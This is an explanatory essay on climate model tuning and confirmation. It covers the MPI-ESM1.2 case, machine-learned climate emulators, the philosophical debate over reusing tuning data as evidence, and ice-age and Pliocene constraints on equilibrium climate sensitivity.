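The Max Planck Institute's group openly tuned its model to the twentieth century, which others may have done informally. According to Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, the group found and corrected programming errors in the model's atmosphere after CMIP5, including some that affected the conservation of energy. The corrected version, finished in October 2013, had an ECS of about 7°C, twice the 3.5°C of its predecessor. Low clouds in the tropics dissolved quickly as the simulated planet warmed, letting in more sunlight.

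The previous model had already warmed more than the real world during the twentieth century, so the new one was bound to do worse. The group did not want to put the errors back and had no adjustable aerosol cooling at the time to offset the extra warming, so it decided to lower the new model's sensitivity. It aimed for 3°C, discussed rejecting anything above 4°C, and would probably have rejected anything below 2°C.

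The usual 150-year run for estimating ECS took too long to repeat after every change. Mauritsen and Roeckner instead used two ten-year runs of the atmosphere alone, which both finished overnight. One used observed sea temperatures, and the other made the sea 4°C warmer everywhere. They estimated λ from the difference in energy flow between the runs, then scaled the older model's known ECS in inverse proportion, so halving λ doubled ECS.

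The most effective change was to the mixing between shallow clouds and the air around them. With weak mixing, rising air stayed moist, climbed higher and rained out efficiently, which left the layer between about one and three kilometres too dry for cloud. Nearly all the low cloud was below that layer, where warming dried it out. Stronger mixing moistened the upper layer, so cloud could form there too. When the climate warmed, cloud gains in the upper layer partly offset losses below. In their first tests, Mauritsen and Roeckner increased the mixing rate tenfold, which removed most of the rise in sensitivity.

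As the group tuned other features, the sensitivity rose again, and a full run of the coupled model gave 4.8°C. The next version had a lower sensitivity, but its Arctic sea ice was too thin and too little rain fell on tropical land. Clouds with more ice lower the sensitivity, because the ice turns to liquid with warming and liquid clouds reflect more sunlight. But icy clouds also let more summer sunlight reach the Arctic, which melts the sea ice. The group finally found another control in the low cloud that forms beneath a layer of warmer air, which allowed an acceptable compromise. The finished model had an ECS of about 2.8°C.

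It matched the record very well. In 100 runs of one version, which differed only through internal variability, the average closely followed the observed warming, and the observations only occasionally fell outside the range of the runs. However, Mauritsen and Roeckner set no limits on the individual feedbacks and acknowledge that these may differ from independent estimates. Errors in the individual feedbacks could therefore cancel out and still give a correct total.

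They also used a two-layer energy-balance model that imitated the full one to test the alternative of keeping the high sensitivity and adding aerosol cooling. With an ECS of 7°C and nothing else changed, the simulated world warmed about 0.5°C too much. Raising the peak aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre corrected the overall warming, but temperatures were then too low from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling had grown until the 1970s and then changed little, whereas greenhouse forcing rose more steadily, so the two could not cancel in every decade. Several of the sensitive CMIP6 models have the same cold period. The timing of past warming therefore adds information to the total and limits how far aerosols can hide a high sensitivity.

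Mauritsen and Roeckner anticipate the objection that nobody should tune a model to a chosen value of the Earth's sensitivity, especially when 3°C has been a well-known best estimate since 1979. They reply that their real target was the temperature record and that they changed the sensitivity only to match it. They also argue that the practice was less new than it seemed. While preparing the previous model, the institute had avoided changing parameters that it thought would affect cloud feedback, and it had seen little reason to add aerosol effects on clouds while past warming looked reasonable. Documenting such decisions is better than making them silently. A group that can change its model's sensitivity at will can also build extreme versions and test them against other evidence, such as ancient climates.

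The argument for openness is convincing, but the distinction between target and means is less convincing. During development the group monitored ECS, not simulated warming, and judged each version by whether its ECS fell within a band around 3°C. It chose 3°C from experience, without working out in detail what the temperature record implied. RealClimate had already accepted in 2016 that the group was probably right to reject 7°C, but not that it was justified in tuning to a specific value. At the very least, the model's ECS of 2.8°C is not independent support for an ECS near 3°C.

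This also affects how to interpret the range of a multi-model ensemble. If development decisions changed feedbacks roughly at random, a few models should have very high sensitivities, for the same reason that uncertainty in λ stretches the upper end of the IPCC's range. Mauritsen and Roeckner found fewer such models in CMIP3 and CMIP5 than this reasoning predicts. The ensembles may have been too small to include them, but groups may also have discarded or repaired them, as the Hamburg group did. By contrast, the Department of Energy's group told Schmidt and colleagues that it had never had a version with an unacceptable sensitivity. Nobody knows how common the practice is, so the upper end of the published range may partly reflect what modellers were willing to release.

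### Emulators trained on past data

Conventional tuning adjusts a limited number of parameters within equations that come largely from physics. Machine-learned climate emulators rely much more on fitting past data. An emulator is a program, usually a neural network, that learns from observations or simulations how the atmosphere changes from one moment to the next. Some replace the entire atmospheric model, while hybrid ones replace only the parameterisations and still use conventional equations to calculate how air moves. Both kinds run much faster than conventional models and can be very accurate in conditions like those in their training data.

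A warmer climate differs from those conditions. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) measured how far the climate has already shifted. They used a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a forecasting model, and divided the years from 1979 to 2025 into five periods. The joint distribution of temperature, rainfall, water vapour and air pressure patterns moved progressively further from that of the first decade. An emulator trained on the past therefore has to work increasingly outside its training conditions, where machine learning is most likely to fail.

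Yet much of the research on emulators includes no test of this kind. Researchers who have run one have usually tried three scenarios at most, often including an unrealistic one in which the sea warms by the same amount everywhere. Most studies that looked at other climates reported some loss of accuracy.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues propose using the seasons instead. An emulator trained only on winters and tested on summers has to handle warmer, moister air under the same laws of physics. To check whether success on this kind of test predicts success under climate change, they trained up to 200 small neural networks to estimate monthly rainfall from temperature, water vapour and the height of a pressure level. They trained each design once on the cooler season, testing it on the warmer one, and once on 1979–1988, testing it on 2019–2025. In three of the four regions studied, the designs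 that did better across seasons also did better across the decades. The relationship became unreliable where climate change had shifted conditions only slightly compared with the seasons.

They then applied the seasonal test to leading hybrid emulators, allowing for any differences in how hard each season is to predict. The emulators became significantly less accurate outside the season on which they had trained. Splitting the task into physically meaningful parts helped substantially, though it made the emulators slightly less accurate under familiar conditions. A network that has learned the parts separately can combine them in ways that never occurred in its training data, where a network that has learned only the whole task would have to extrapolate.

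The link between seasons and decades concerns how designs rank, so it can help researchers choose between designs but not estimate how large the errors will be after three degrees of warming. The small networks also estimated one variable a month at a time, which is easier than running a climate forward for decades. An emulator that fails in an unfamiliar summer is probably unsafe to use for 2100. But carbon dioxide barely changes between seasons, so passing that test doesn't show that an emulator can handle the forcing that will make 2100 different.

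## Whether data used for tuning can also support a model

The IPCC's 2007 report said that a model's agreement with an observed quantity cannot build confidence in the model if modellers tuned it to that quantity. Its 2013 report repeated the rule and added that quantities closely related to those used in tuning provide only weak tests. Steele and Werndl (2016), two philosophers who reject the rule, call it the "intuitive position" in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*.

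The rule requires use-novel evidence, meaning evidence that the modellers did not use in building the model. In double counting, modellers use the same data to set the parameters and then to support the finished model. Use-novel evidence can be older than the model. Philosophers once debated whether a prediction had to come before the measurement, and many dropped that requirement because it conflicted with their intuitions and with the history of science. Douglas and Magnus point out in *State of the field* that this made novelty harder to check, since dates are easy to verify but it is hard to establish what scientists used while building a theory. It is especially hard in climate science, where practically every modeller has seen the graph of global temperature.

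### Why double counting seems wrong

Douglas and Magnus describe three scientists. The first predicts a result, runs the experiment and is right. The second collects the evidence and then alters her theory to fit it. The third secretly does the same, but announces the result as a prediction. Most people would call the third a cheat, which makes sense only if a correct prediction supports a theory better than a fit made afterwards.

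Overfitting is one reason to think that data used for tuning supports a model less than new data does. A complicated enough curve can pass through every point on a graph, but it then follows the random errors as well as the real pattern and predicts new points badly. A curve that predicts new points well has probably not been fitted to the errors.

Compensating errors are another reason to doubt that a match with tuning data supports a model. Steele and Werndl accept that scientists are right to distrust a match that depends on an ad hoc repair, because the repair improves the fit but makes the model less plausible, and the model may be no more reliable than before.

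### The Bayesian reply

But double counting, in which the same data both produce a hypothesis and support it, is sometimes clearly harmless. In an example that Douglas and Magnus take from Hitchcock and Sober, Marsha reads 150 centimetres on a tape measure and concludes that her desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide.

Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that tuning can work in the same way. They distinguish a type of model, which has adjustable parameters, from its versions, which have fixed parameters. Tuning compares the versions with the data. In Bayesian terms, the data support one version over another if they were more probable under that version. Few people would object to this, but Steele and Werndl also make the controversial claim that the same data can support one type of model over another.

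To compare types, Steele and Werndl average over the versions:

Pr(E | B) = Pr(E | B₁) × Pr(B₁ | B) + Pr(E | B₂) × Pr(B₂ | B) + …

Pr(E | B₁) is the probability of the data if version 1 of type B is right. Pr(B₁ | B) is the probability, before anyone looks at the data, that version 1 is the right one if type B is right.

Suppose that types A and B each have ten equally likely settings. Type A fits the data at one setting and type B at five. Let the data have probability q at any setting that fits and practically zero at the others. Then

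Pr(E | A) = 1/10 × q = 0.1q

Pr(E | B) = 5/10 × q = 0.5q

The data favour B over A by 5 to 1. If the two types were equally probable beforehand and were the only possibilities, B now has a probability of 5/6. The same calculation also does the tuning, so the data are used only once. Given A, the probability that its one fitting setting is right rises from 10% to 100%. Given B, the probability of each of its five fitting settings rises from 10% to 20%.

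The plausibility of the settings matters too. If independent measurements had made A's one good setting 60% likely and B's five good settings 30% likely in total, the same data would favour A by 2 to 1.

The philosopher John Worrall holds that data used to construct a specific theory within an accepted framework support that theory but not the framework. Steele and Werndl agree if scientists are already certain of the framework, since nothing could then raise its probability. If they are not certain, support for the framework, or model type, depends on how well its settings fit the data on average, compared with those of rival types. A type flexible enough to match almost any record has a lower average fit, because most of its settings will match records other than the real one.

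Steele and Werndl say climate scientists already reason like this. In 2002 Harvey and Kaufmann compared simple climate models that included natural and human forcings with models that included only human forcings. They tried aerosol forcings from 0 to −3 watts per square metre and climate sensitivities from 1 to 5°C. The versions that best matched past temperatures all included natural forcings and had aerosol forcings between 0 and −1.5 watts per square metre. The same temperature record thus narrowed the range of aerosol forcing and supported models with natural forcings over those without.

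Such a comparison can favour neither model, as it did with two studies by Knutti and colleagues from 2002 and 2003. Both started from an estimate of −1 ± 1 for the aerosol effect on clouds, and the versions that matched the record covered the same range of values in both. Steele and Werndl argue that if the earlier model had needed values between −2.7 and −1, the record would have supported the later model, whose values were more plausible. Under the starting estimate, the probability of that range is about 46%, and the probability of the later model's actual range, −1.5 to 0.2, is about 58%. But if values within each range fitted equally often, the record would have favoured the later model by only about 1.3 to 1.

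### Statistical corrections for reusing data

Double counting is also allowed in conventional statistics. Steele and Werndl's example is a 2007 study by Stone and colleagues, who explained global temperatures from 1940 to 2005 as a sum of four patterns, for greenhouse gases, sulfates, volcanoes and the sun. They estimated the strength of each pattern from the temperature record and kept those whose strength differed significantly from zero, which were all but the sun's. They therefore used the same record both to estimate the strengths and to choose among 16 possible combinations of patterns.

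Cross-validation gives novel data a larger role. A statistician fits the model to all the data points but one, checks its prediction for the missing point, and repeats this until every point has been left out once. Each check uses a point that was left out of that fit, but over the whole procedure every point is used for both tuning and testing.

The Akaike information criterion uses no novel data, but charges for their absence. For n data points and p adjustable parameters, a model's score is

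−ln(L)/n + p/n + p(p + 1) / (n(n − p − 1))

where L is the probability of the data at the best-fitting parameter values, and lower scores are better. The first term flatters the model, because the same data chose the parameters. The other terms correct for that. With 30 data points, going from one parameter to four is worthwhile only if it makes the data about 42 times more probable.

Neither method transfers easily to a full climate model. Both assume that the data points are independent, but temperatures in successive years are not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* also notes that it is unclear how many degrees of freedom such a model has, and therefore what p should be.

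### Evidence that scientists have already used

Steele and Werndl still consider it a mistake to count the same evidence twice. They imagine a detective who finds an earring and strands of hair and concludes from them that a rich visitor is the most likely murderer. The detective cannot then cite the earring and the hair as further evidence against her, because he has already used them to reach that conclusion. In the worked case, counting the record a second time would turn odds of 5 to 1 into 25 to 1.

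Climate modellers could easily make this mistake without noticing. They developed today's types of model knowing roughly how much the planet had warmed, and had presumably dismissed many types that could not have matched that warming. Their initial confidence in the surviving types may therefore already reflect the temperature record. Steele and Werndl propose estimating how plausible each type would have seemed to someone who did not know the record, which they admit is tricky. This would make it unnecessary to hold back part of the record, but it is hard to see how anyone could check the estimate.

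### What untuned success adds

In a talk, *Model Tuning and Predictivism* (Frisch, 2014), the philosopher Mathias Frisch argued against both the IPCC's rule and Steele and Werndl's view. He defended a position between them, "weak predictivism", according to which tuned data can support a model but successful predictions sometimes support it more. He published a fuller argument in 2015, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* summarises: if a model simulates a variable well without tuning, scientists have more reason to think that it represents the key processes correctly. A match achieved by tuning could instead come from the model's flexibility or from errors that cancel, as when strong aerosol cooling hides a high climate sensitivity.

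*A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning* (Frisch, 2014) describes predictive success as evidence that a climate model has good features that are "epistemically opaque", or difficult to detect in any other way. Frisch's reasoning therefore depends on how hard it is to tell whether a model represents the processes correctly. If scientists were already confident that it did, success on data not used for tuning would no longer be better evidence for the model than success on data used for tuning.

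The numbers from the worked case help show how far the two sides disagree. Suppose that models with sound physics match the record at five of their ten settings, and models with a serious flaw match at only one. If a group picks a setting without consulting the record and gets a match, that result is five times as probable with sound physics as with a serious flaw, so it is good evidence that the physics is sound. If another group tries all ten settings and reports only that it found a match, the report is no evidence, because the group would have found one with either kind of model. But if the group also says how many settings matched, readers have all the calculation requires, and it no longer matters whether anyone chose a setting in advance.

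Frisch could accept all of this, and so could Steele and Werndl. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article that Steele and Werndl helped to write describes their argument as the limited claim that logic contains no general ban on using the same data for tuning and confirmation. Frisch does not defend such a ban. In *Calibration, Validation, and Confirmation* (2019), he says that tuning data do not confirm a model to the same extent as data it successfully predicts, and he presents this as a general feature of complex simulation models. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about what scientists know in practice.

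Scientists can know a lot when the model is simple. Knutti and colleagues, for example, could search the whole range of settings and record which ones matched. A centre with a full climate model usually releases one tuned version and rarely publishes the details of the testing that led to it, which leaves outsiders in the position Frisch describes. Perturbed-parameter ensembles help by showing how often a model matches, but they don't show whether it matches because errors cancel. Frisch seems to be right about most of the models behind the IPCC's projections, but the IPCC's flat prohibition is still too strong. By RealClimate's figures, twentieth-century warming in CMIP5 models ranged from 0.25 to 1.17°C, so a close match told scientists something about a model even if its builders had hoped for one.

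The history of a machine learning model is even harder to establish. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) points out that the training data of many popular models are not public, so users cannot tell which data are use-novel. The usual alternative is to test a model on data unlike its training data, but in practice the boundary between similar and dissimilar data is unclear, and so is the strength of the evidence.

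### Confirming a use, not a model

These arguments are about whether data can support a model, but every climate model is known to be false in some respects. Simulated temperatures are several degrees off in many regions, even in models that reproduce the change in global temperature well. Elisabeth Lloyd and Wendy Parker disagreed about what a good match can confirm in that case. In *Confirmation and Climate Models* (Lloyd and Parker 2009), Lloyd argued that a model gains support by matching one variable after another. Parker replied, in *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, that the matches might confirm hypotheses about what a model is adequate for, but not the model itself.

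Such a hypothesis must specify the model's use and the acceptable error. Steele and Werndl give the example that a certain model, run from certain starting conditions, can predict the change in global temperature over the next fifty years to within half a degree under a given emissions scenario. A model could meet that standard and still be useless for predicting rainfall in London. The hypothesis also determines which data matter. Past rainfall is relevant to a claim about temperature only if scientists understand how the two are connected.

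What a match to tuning data can support depends on the model's purpose. Harvey and Kaufmann wanted to explain past warming, so past temperatures were relevant evidence. Knutti and colleagues wanted to predict temperatures up to 2100, so they also had to assume that a model version's past success is evidence of its future success. If it isn't, past data are equally probable under every version, and the likelihood ratio between any two versions is 1. Keeping half the record for an independent test would not help, because that half would be just as irrelevant as the half used for tuning.

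Comparing the available models is also not enough if none of them is adequate, because a ratio of 5 to 1 for B over A is compatible with both being wrong. To say that the data support B outright, scientists need the probability of the data if some unknown alternative is right, and nobody can calculate that for a model that nobody has described. Steele and Werndl read Knutti and colleagues as thinking that their good match raised confidence in their projections. Stainforth and colleagues would deny that, and the dispute doesn't depend on whether anyone had tuned to the data.

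Joel Katzav, another philosopher, doubts that scientists can usually establish that a model is adequate for a future use. He argues that they tend to rely on climate models, the very things being tested, to decide what sort of past match would count as evidence. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* replies that such assessments succeed elsewhere in science, for example with models of ideal gases, and that success depends on the case. The reply is fair, but scientists can test a gas model under the conditions in which they will use it. A climate model tuned to a world with an ice-covered Arctic has not been tested under ice-free conditions there.

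### From past fit to future reliability

A past match is not enough to justify relying on a projection, so Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017), in *Building confidence in climate model projections*, consider three things together: how well the model matches observations, whether other models agree with it, and whether established knowledge independently supports its components. Each can make up for some of the weaknesses of the others. A match is less likely to come from cancelling errors if laboratory physics or detailed cloud measurements support each component separately. Comparison with observations may reveal a process that all the models lack. Well-founded components can still interact badly, which only running the whole model will show.

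Scoring a model on past rainfall is easy, as Knutti et al. (2017) observe, but scientists have no agreed way to convert that score into a measure of skill for a projection. In a later essay, Knutti emphasizes understanding the processes behind a change, so that models "do the right thing for the right reason".

That would also settle much of the argument about tuning, since a scientist who could inspect the reasons directly would not need success on data not used for tuning as a sign of them. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg think this kind of understanding is largely unattainable, because the parts of a climate model interact so much, and contain so many improvised fixes, that tracing an error to one of them is often very hard. Others disagree. Ryan O'Loughlin (2023) identifies several methods that climate scientists have used to diagnose errors, and suggests that a catalogue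 of known error types would make future diagnoses easier.

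## Tests against ice ages and warm periods of the distant past

The dispute over tuning matters less when modellers can test a model on data they did not use to build it. Ancient climates are a good source of such data because modellers seldom tune to them. In *Joint constraints on climate sensitivity in a coupled GCM using palaeoclimate reconstructions*, Edwards, Rougier and Collins (2012) value ancient climates because the evidence about them is independent of modern observations.

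The changes were also large. At the Last Glacial Maximum, about 21,000 years ago, ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe, and the total forcing was roughly twice that of doubled carbon dioxide, in the opposite direction. The resulting change stands out clearly from internal variability. It also lasted long enough for the ocean to adjust, so R is close to zero in the energy balance R = F + λT, and λ can be calculated from the forcing and temperature without estimating how fast the ocean takes up heat.

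The most useful warm period is the mid-Pliocene, a little over three million years ago. In *Mid-Pliocene climate forcing, sea surface temperature patterns*, Dvorak, Armour and colleagues (2025) put the period's carbon dioxide at about 400 parts per million, similar to today's, and its temperature at 3 to 4°C above the pre-industrial level. The warm periods of 127,000 and 6,000 years ago make poorer tests because they differed from the pre-industrial climate mainly in how sunlight was spread over the seasons and latitudes, so the global temperature changed too little to reveal much about sensitivity.

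### Temperatures and forcings before instruments

Scientists infer ancient temperatures from proxies, natural materials whose make-up depended on the temperature when they formed. Tiny sea creatures called foraminifera build shells that contain more magnesium in warmer water. Some algae change the structure of certain fatty molecules as the water warms, and these molecules survive in the sediment. The mix of species in a layer of sediment also indicates temperature. Researchers measure these relationships in the modern ocean and apply them to old samples. The resulting temperature estimates contain errors if saltiness, acidity or the season of growth also affected the material.

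Air bubbles in ice cores provide a different kind of check, because a colder ocean dissolves more of the inert gases and leaves less of them in the air. Seltzer, Davidson and colleagues (2024), in *Global ocean cooling of 2.3°C during the last glacial maximum*, use this evidence to estimate that the ocean was then 2.27 ± 0.46°C colder than before industrialisation. That is an average over the whole ocean, including the deep water, so it is not directly comparable with estimates for the surface.

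Proxies come from scattered sites, with few in the Southern Ocean, so researchers fill the gaps using data assimilation. They start from a set of model simulations, which indicate how temperatures in different places tend to vary together. They then shift the simulated temperatures towards the proxies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The resulting global map is partly a product of climate models. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2024) compares four such maps of the ice age, two of which start from simulations by versions of the same model.

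Estimates of the global cooling have grown. A 2020 assessment of climate sensitivity by the World Climate Research Programme used 5°C, plus or minus 1. Cooper and colleagues prefer 6°C, plus or minus 1, citing newer reconstructions.

Some of the forcing is well known. Ice-age air trapped in ice cores contains about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 280 before industrialisation, and astronomers can calculate the Earth's orbit at the time. Geologists reconstruct the ice sheets from the marks they left on the land and past sea levels. Dust and vegetation are much harder to reconstruct. The Pliocene is older than any continuous ice core, so scientists must infer even its carbon dioxide from proxies.

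### Ice-age cooling across models

If models with a high ECS also simulate a colder ice age, the actual ice age temperature may indicate which values of ECS are plausible. Early attempts mostly varied the parameters of a single model. Schmittner and colleagues, in *Climate Sensitivity Estimated from Temperature Reconstructions of the Last Glacial Maximum* (2011), estimated 2.3°C this way, with a 66% range of only 1.7 to 2.6°C. But other single-model studies gave best estimates of up to 3.6°C, and versions of one model generally cover a narrower range of behaviour than models with different formulas.

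Comparisons between different models have included very few models. In 2006 Michel Crucifix found no relationship between ice-age cooling and ECS, but he had only four models. Hargreaves, Annan and colleagues (2012), in *Can the Last Glacial Maximum constrain climate sensitivity?*, used seven from the second phase of the Paleoclimate Modelling Intercomparison Project (PMIP), the equivalent of CMIP for ancient climates. Global cooling in these models ranged from 3.5 to 5.7°C and again had no correlation with ECS.

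Across the models, tropical cooling during the last ice age was correlated with equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS). This makes physical sense because the tropics are far from the ice sheets and greenhouse gases account for more of the forcing there. Hargreaves and colleagues calculated the correlation between local cooling and ECS across the globe and found that it was significant, and in the expected direction, over 27% of the area. When they randomly shuffled the ECS values among the models, an area that large appeared only 2% of the time. They admit that they chose the band from 20°S to 30°N partly because the correlation was high there, although earlier work with a single model had already pointed to the tropics.

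In the model values that Hargreaves and colleagues list, each extra degree of tropical cooling goes with about 1.2°C more ECS. The proxies indicated 1.8°C of tropical cooling, less than most of the models simulated. A straight line fitted to the models gives an ECS of 2.3°C for that much cooling, with a 90% range of 0.5 to 4.0°C. Hargreaves and colleagues also weighted the models by how well they matched the proxies, which gave 2.5°C, and they used this as their headline figure.

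Neither estimate is very reliable. The least sensitive of the seven models, ECBILT, has a simplified atmosphere, and leaving it out lowers the correlation from 0.80 to 0.64, which is not statistically significant for six models. The experiment also omitted dust, and a rough correction for it lowers both estimates to 2.0°C. A later revision of the proxy estimate of tropical cooling, from 1.8 to 2.2°C, raises the straight-line estimate to 2.8°C.

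Hargreaves and colleagues presented their result as a hypothesis to test on the next generation of models, but the seven models in PMIP's third phase showed no significant correlation. In 2014 Gavin Schmidt and others combined the 14 models from both generations and estimated an ECS between 1.6 and 4.5°C, with a midpoint of about 3.1°C. In a 2015 talk, *Is the PMIP ensemble large enough?*, Hargreaves and Annan asked whether the relationship was real but hidden. They thought it might reappear in a much larger ensemble, or in one with a wider range of sensitivities.

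Renoult, Annan and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian framework for emergent constraints*, added the first four models from the fourth phase. The relationship is reversed in these four, though so few models are only weak evidence against the hypothesis. The most sensitive model, with an ECS of 3.6°C, simulated 1.75°C of tropical cooling, while the least sensitive, with an ECS of 1.8°C, simulated 2.4°C.

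Renoult and colleagues then kept only the latest version of each model, which left 11 for the ice age and 11 for the Pliocene:

| Evidence | Median ECS (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Last Glacial Maximum | 2.7 | 0.7–5.2 |
| Mid-Pliocene | 2.3 | 0.4–4.5 |
| Both | 2.5 | 0.8–4.0 |

The combined range is narrower because a value of ECS has to fit both a cold and a warm climate. The calculation assumes that the errors in the two are unrelated, although three of the models appear in both sets. The proxy estimate for warming in the Pliocene tropics is 0.8°C plus or minus 1.6°C, a range that includes cooling. With evidence this weak, the starting assumption about ECS also affects the answer, and Renoult and colleagues started from a broad distribution that peaked at 2.5°C. If the real Earth lies twice as far from the line as the models typically do, the upper limit from the ice age rises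 from 5.2°C to 6.3°C.

### A good modern record and an implausible ice age

Scientists can use the ice age to find a fault in a single model even when the relationship across models is weak. NCAR's model CESM2 reproduced the size of the warming since 1850 and matched modern observations better than its predecessor on many measures, including the amount of liquid water in clouds over the Southern Ocean. But its ECS was 5.3°C, and no earlier version had exceeded 4°C.

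Under ice-age conditions, CESM2 cooled by more than 11°C, whereas the proxies indicated 4.4 to 6.8°C. It also overestimated the warmth of the Pliocene and of the early Eocene, a very hot period about 50 million years ago. To find the cause, Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2022), in *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2*, ran the model on a coarser grid and replaced its new cloud formulas with the old ones, one at a time. They measured the cooling after 100 simulated years and estimated ECS separately with a simplified ocean, which gives higher values for the standard model:

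| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age cooling (°C) | ECS (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| All old cloud formulas | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Old formula for turbulence | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Old formula for droplets and crystals | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Old formula for how ice forms | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| New formulas, limit on ice crystals removed | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Same, with shorter time steps | 6.4 | 4.0 |

The turbulence formula made almost no difference, so the problem lay in the formulas for droplets and ice. Going back to the old formulas would have fixed the ice age simulation, but the new ones had a better physical basis. Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for errors in the new ones and found a limit on the number of ice crystals in a cloud. The limit dated from an older version of the model, and nobody had updated it when the formula for ice formation changed. New ice could add to the mass of the crystals but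 not to their number, so the crystals became too large and fell out of the cloud too fast.

Removing the limit left more ice in the clouds, which lowered the sensitivity, as it had in the Hamburg group's model. But at some heights the model then had about ten times as many ice crystals as measurements show. Calculating the cloud processes every 75 seconds instead of every 600 largely corrected this. It also weakened the cloud feedback further, for reasons Zhu and colleagues could not fully explain.

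After some minor tuning, the revised model had an ECS of 3.9°C. Its ice age was 6.7°C colder than the pre-industrial climate after 500 simulated years and was on course to reach 7.3°C colder, which was still slightly too cold. Yet it simulated about 1.1°C of warming between 1850 and 2014, much as the original had. Both versions matched the record because the cooling caused by aerosols' effect on clouds had shrunk along with the ECS, from 1.7 to 1.3 watts per square metre. Kiehl had found the same compensation between models from different groups.

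Another reason the modern record could not distinguish the two versions is that their sensitivities are similar, at 3.4 and 3.2°C, when estimated from only the first 20 years after carbon dioxide quadruples. Most of the difference develops later, so a century of gradual warming would barely reveal it.

Zhu and colleagues chose the changes by their effect on the simulated ice age, so the ice age is no longer an independent test of the revised model. But the outdated limit was a real mistake. The revised model also matches satellite data better on the extent of clouds and their split between ice and liquid, though not on where they reflect sunlight. Zhu and colleagues planned to test the model on the Eocene.

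### From cooling to sensitivity

Scientists can also estimate ECS directly from the ice age's forcing and cooling. The 2020 assessment put the forcing from ice sheets and the lower sea level at −3.2 watts per square metre, from vegetation at −1.1, from dust at −1.0, from methane at −0.6 and from nitrous oxide at −0.3. The drop in carbon dioxide adds about −2.2, for a total of −8.4. With 6°C of cooling and R at zero,

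λ = −F/T = −(−8.4)/(−6) = −1.4

and dividing the assessment's forcing for doubled carbon dioxide, 4.0, by 1.4 gives an ECS of 2.9°C.

This result is sensitive to its inputs. The forcing other than carbon dioxide is uncertain by about 2 watts per square metre, which alone would allow an ECS from 2.3 to 3.8°C. A cooling of 5°C would give an ECS of 2.4°C, and a cooling of 7°C would give 3.3°C. Some researchers also treat dust and vegetation as feedbacks rather than forcing, because they respond to temperature. Doing so in the calculation above would raise the ECS from 2.9 to 3.8°C. That figure would be less relevant to future warming, because it would include the effects of ice-age changes in dust and plant cover, and warming will not cause the opposite changes.

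The calculation assumes as well that λ was the same in the ice age as it is today. The assessment took colder climates to be less sensitive and adjusted for this. Cooper and colleagues argue that a larger effect works in the opposite direction, because feedbacks depend on where the ocean cools and not just by how much. The choice of adjustment matters a great deal:

| Adjustment to λ | λ for modern warming | ECS (°C) |
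|---|---|---|
| None | −1.40 | 2.9 |
| Colder climates less sensitive (+0.30) | −1.10 | 3.6 |
| Temperature and location together (−0.37) | −1.77 | 2.3 |

### Where the ocean cooled

All four maps that Cooper and colleagues compared show especially strong cooling in the North Pacific and North Atlantic, at around 40°N. In simulations, the ice sheets caused this by reflecting sunlight and diverting the winds. The cooler water encouraged low cloud, which reflected still more sunlight. The tropical seas where air rises in deep storms cooled less. Temperature changes there are strongly limited, because warmer seas lose more heat to space and cooler seas lose less. When carbon dioxide doubles, there are no such ice sheets to concentrate the temperature change in the north, so low cloud should amplify it less.

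To measure the difference, Cooper and colleagues ran five atmosphere models over fixed sea temperatures from a pre-industrial ocean, an ocean adjusted to doubled carbon dioxide, and the ice-age maps. They kept the forcing unchanged and, like the Hamburg group, estimated λ from the differences in energy flow between the runs. On average, λ was 0.40 more negative under doubled carbon dioxide than in the ice age. After allowing for differences between the maps, their final estimate of the difference was 0.37, plus or minus 0.23.

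Cooper and colleagues also used three of the models to separate the effect of where temperatures change from the effect of how warm or cold the climate is overall. They scaled down both the ice-age and the carbon dioxide patterns until each changed the average sea temperature by only half a degree, so that overall warmth or cold could hardly matter. Most of the difference in λ between the two patterns remained. Colder climates appeared to be somewhat less sensitive, as the assessment had assumed, but the pattern had a larger effect.

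With the uncertainties included, the ice age alone gives an ECS of 2.4°C, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 5.0°C. Combining it with the assessment's other evidence gives 2.9°C, with a range of 2.1 to 4.1°C. This upper limit is below the 5°C of the IPCC's very likely range, but it rises to 4.7°C if the calculation starts by treating every value of ECS as equally likely.

The correction also depends on simulated clouds, the least certain part of the models under test. One of the five atmosphere models comes from CESM2 and has the cloud physics that Zhu and colleagues had to revise. The effect has the same direction in all five, which is reassuring. The maps differ more, particularly in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean. The effect changed sign in one run, which used a version of a map that showed much of the Southern Ocean as warmer during the ice age than before industrialisation. Proxies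 for sea temperature and Antarctic sea ice make such warmth unlikely.

### A warmer Pliocene

Recent reconstructions of the Pliocene seemed to point to a much higher sensitivity. They put the period's temperature about 4°C above pre-industrial, up from about 3°C in earlier assessments, which implies an ECS of 4.8°C if the feedbacks were the same as today's. The higher temperature would also raise the low Pliocene-based estimate of ECS by Renoult and colleagues, if the tropics were warmer too.

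Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026), in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, applied their method to the Pliocene and again found that the feedbacks differed from those under doubled carbon dioxide. Greenland and West Antarctica had less ice, forests grew further north, and some sea passages had not yet opened. These conditions warmed the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean more than carbon dioxide alone would have done, and low cloud thinned over both. In all five atmosphere models, the climate was more sensitive to the Pliocene's mix of forcings than to doubled carbon dioxide. Correcting the Pliocene and ice age evidence for the differences in feedbacks, and combining it with the other evidence, gives an ECS of 2.8°C, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 4.0°C.

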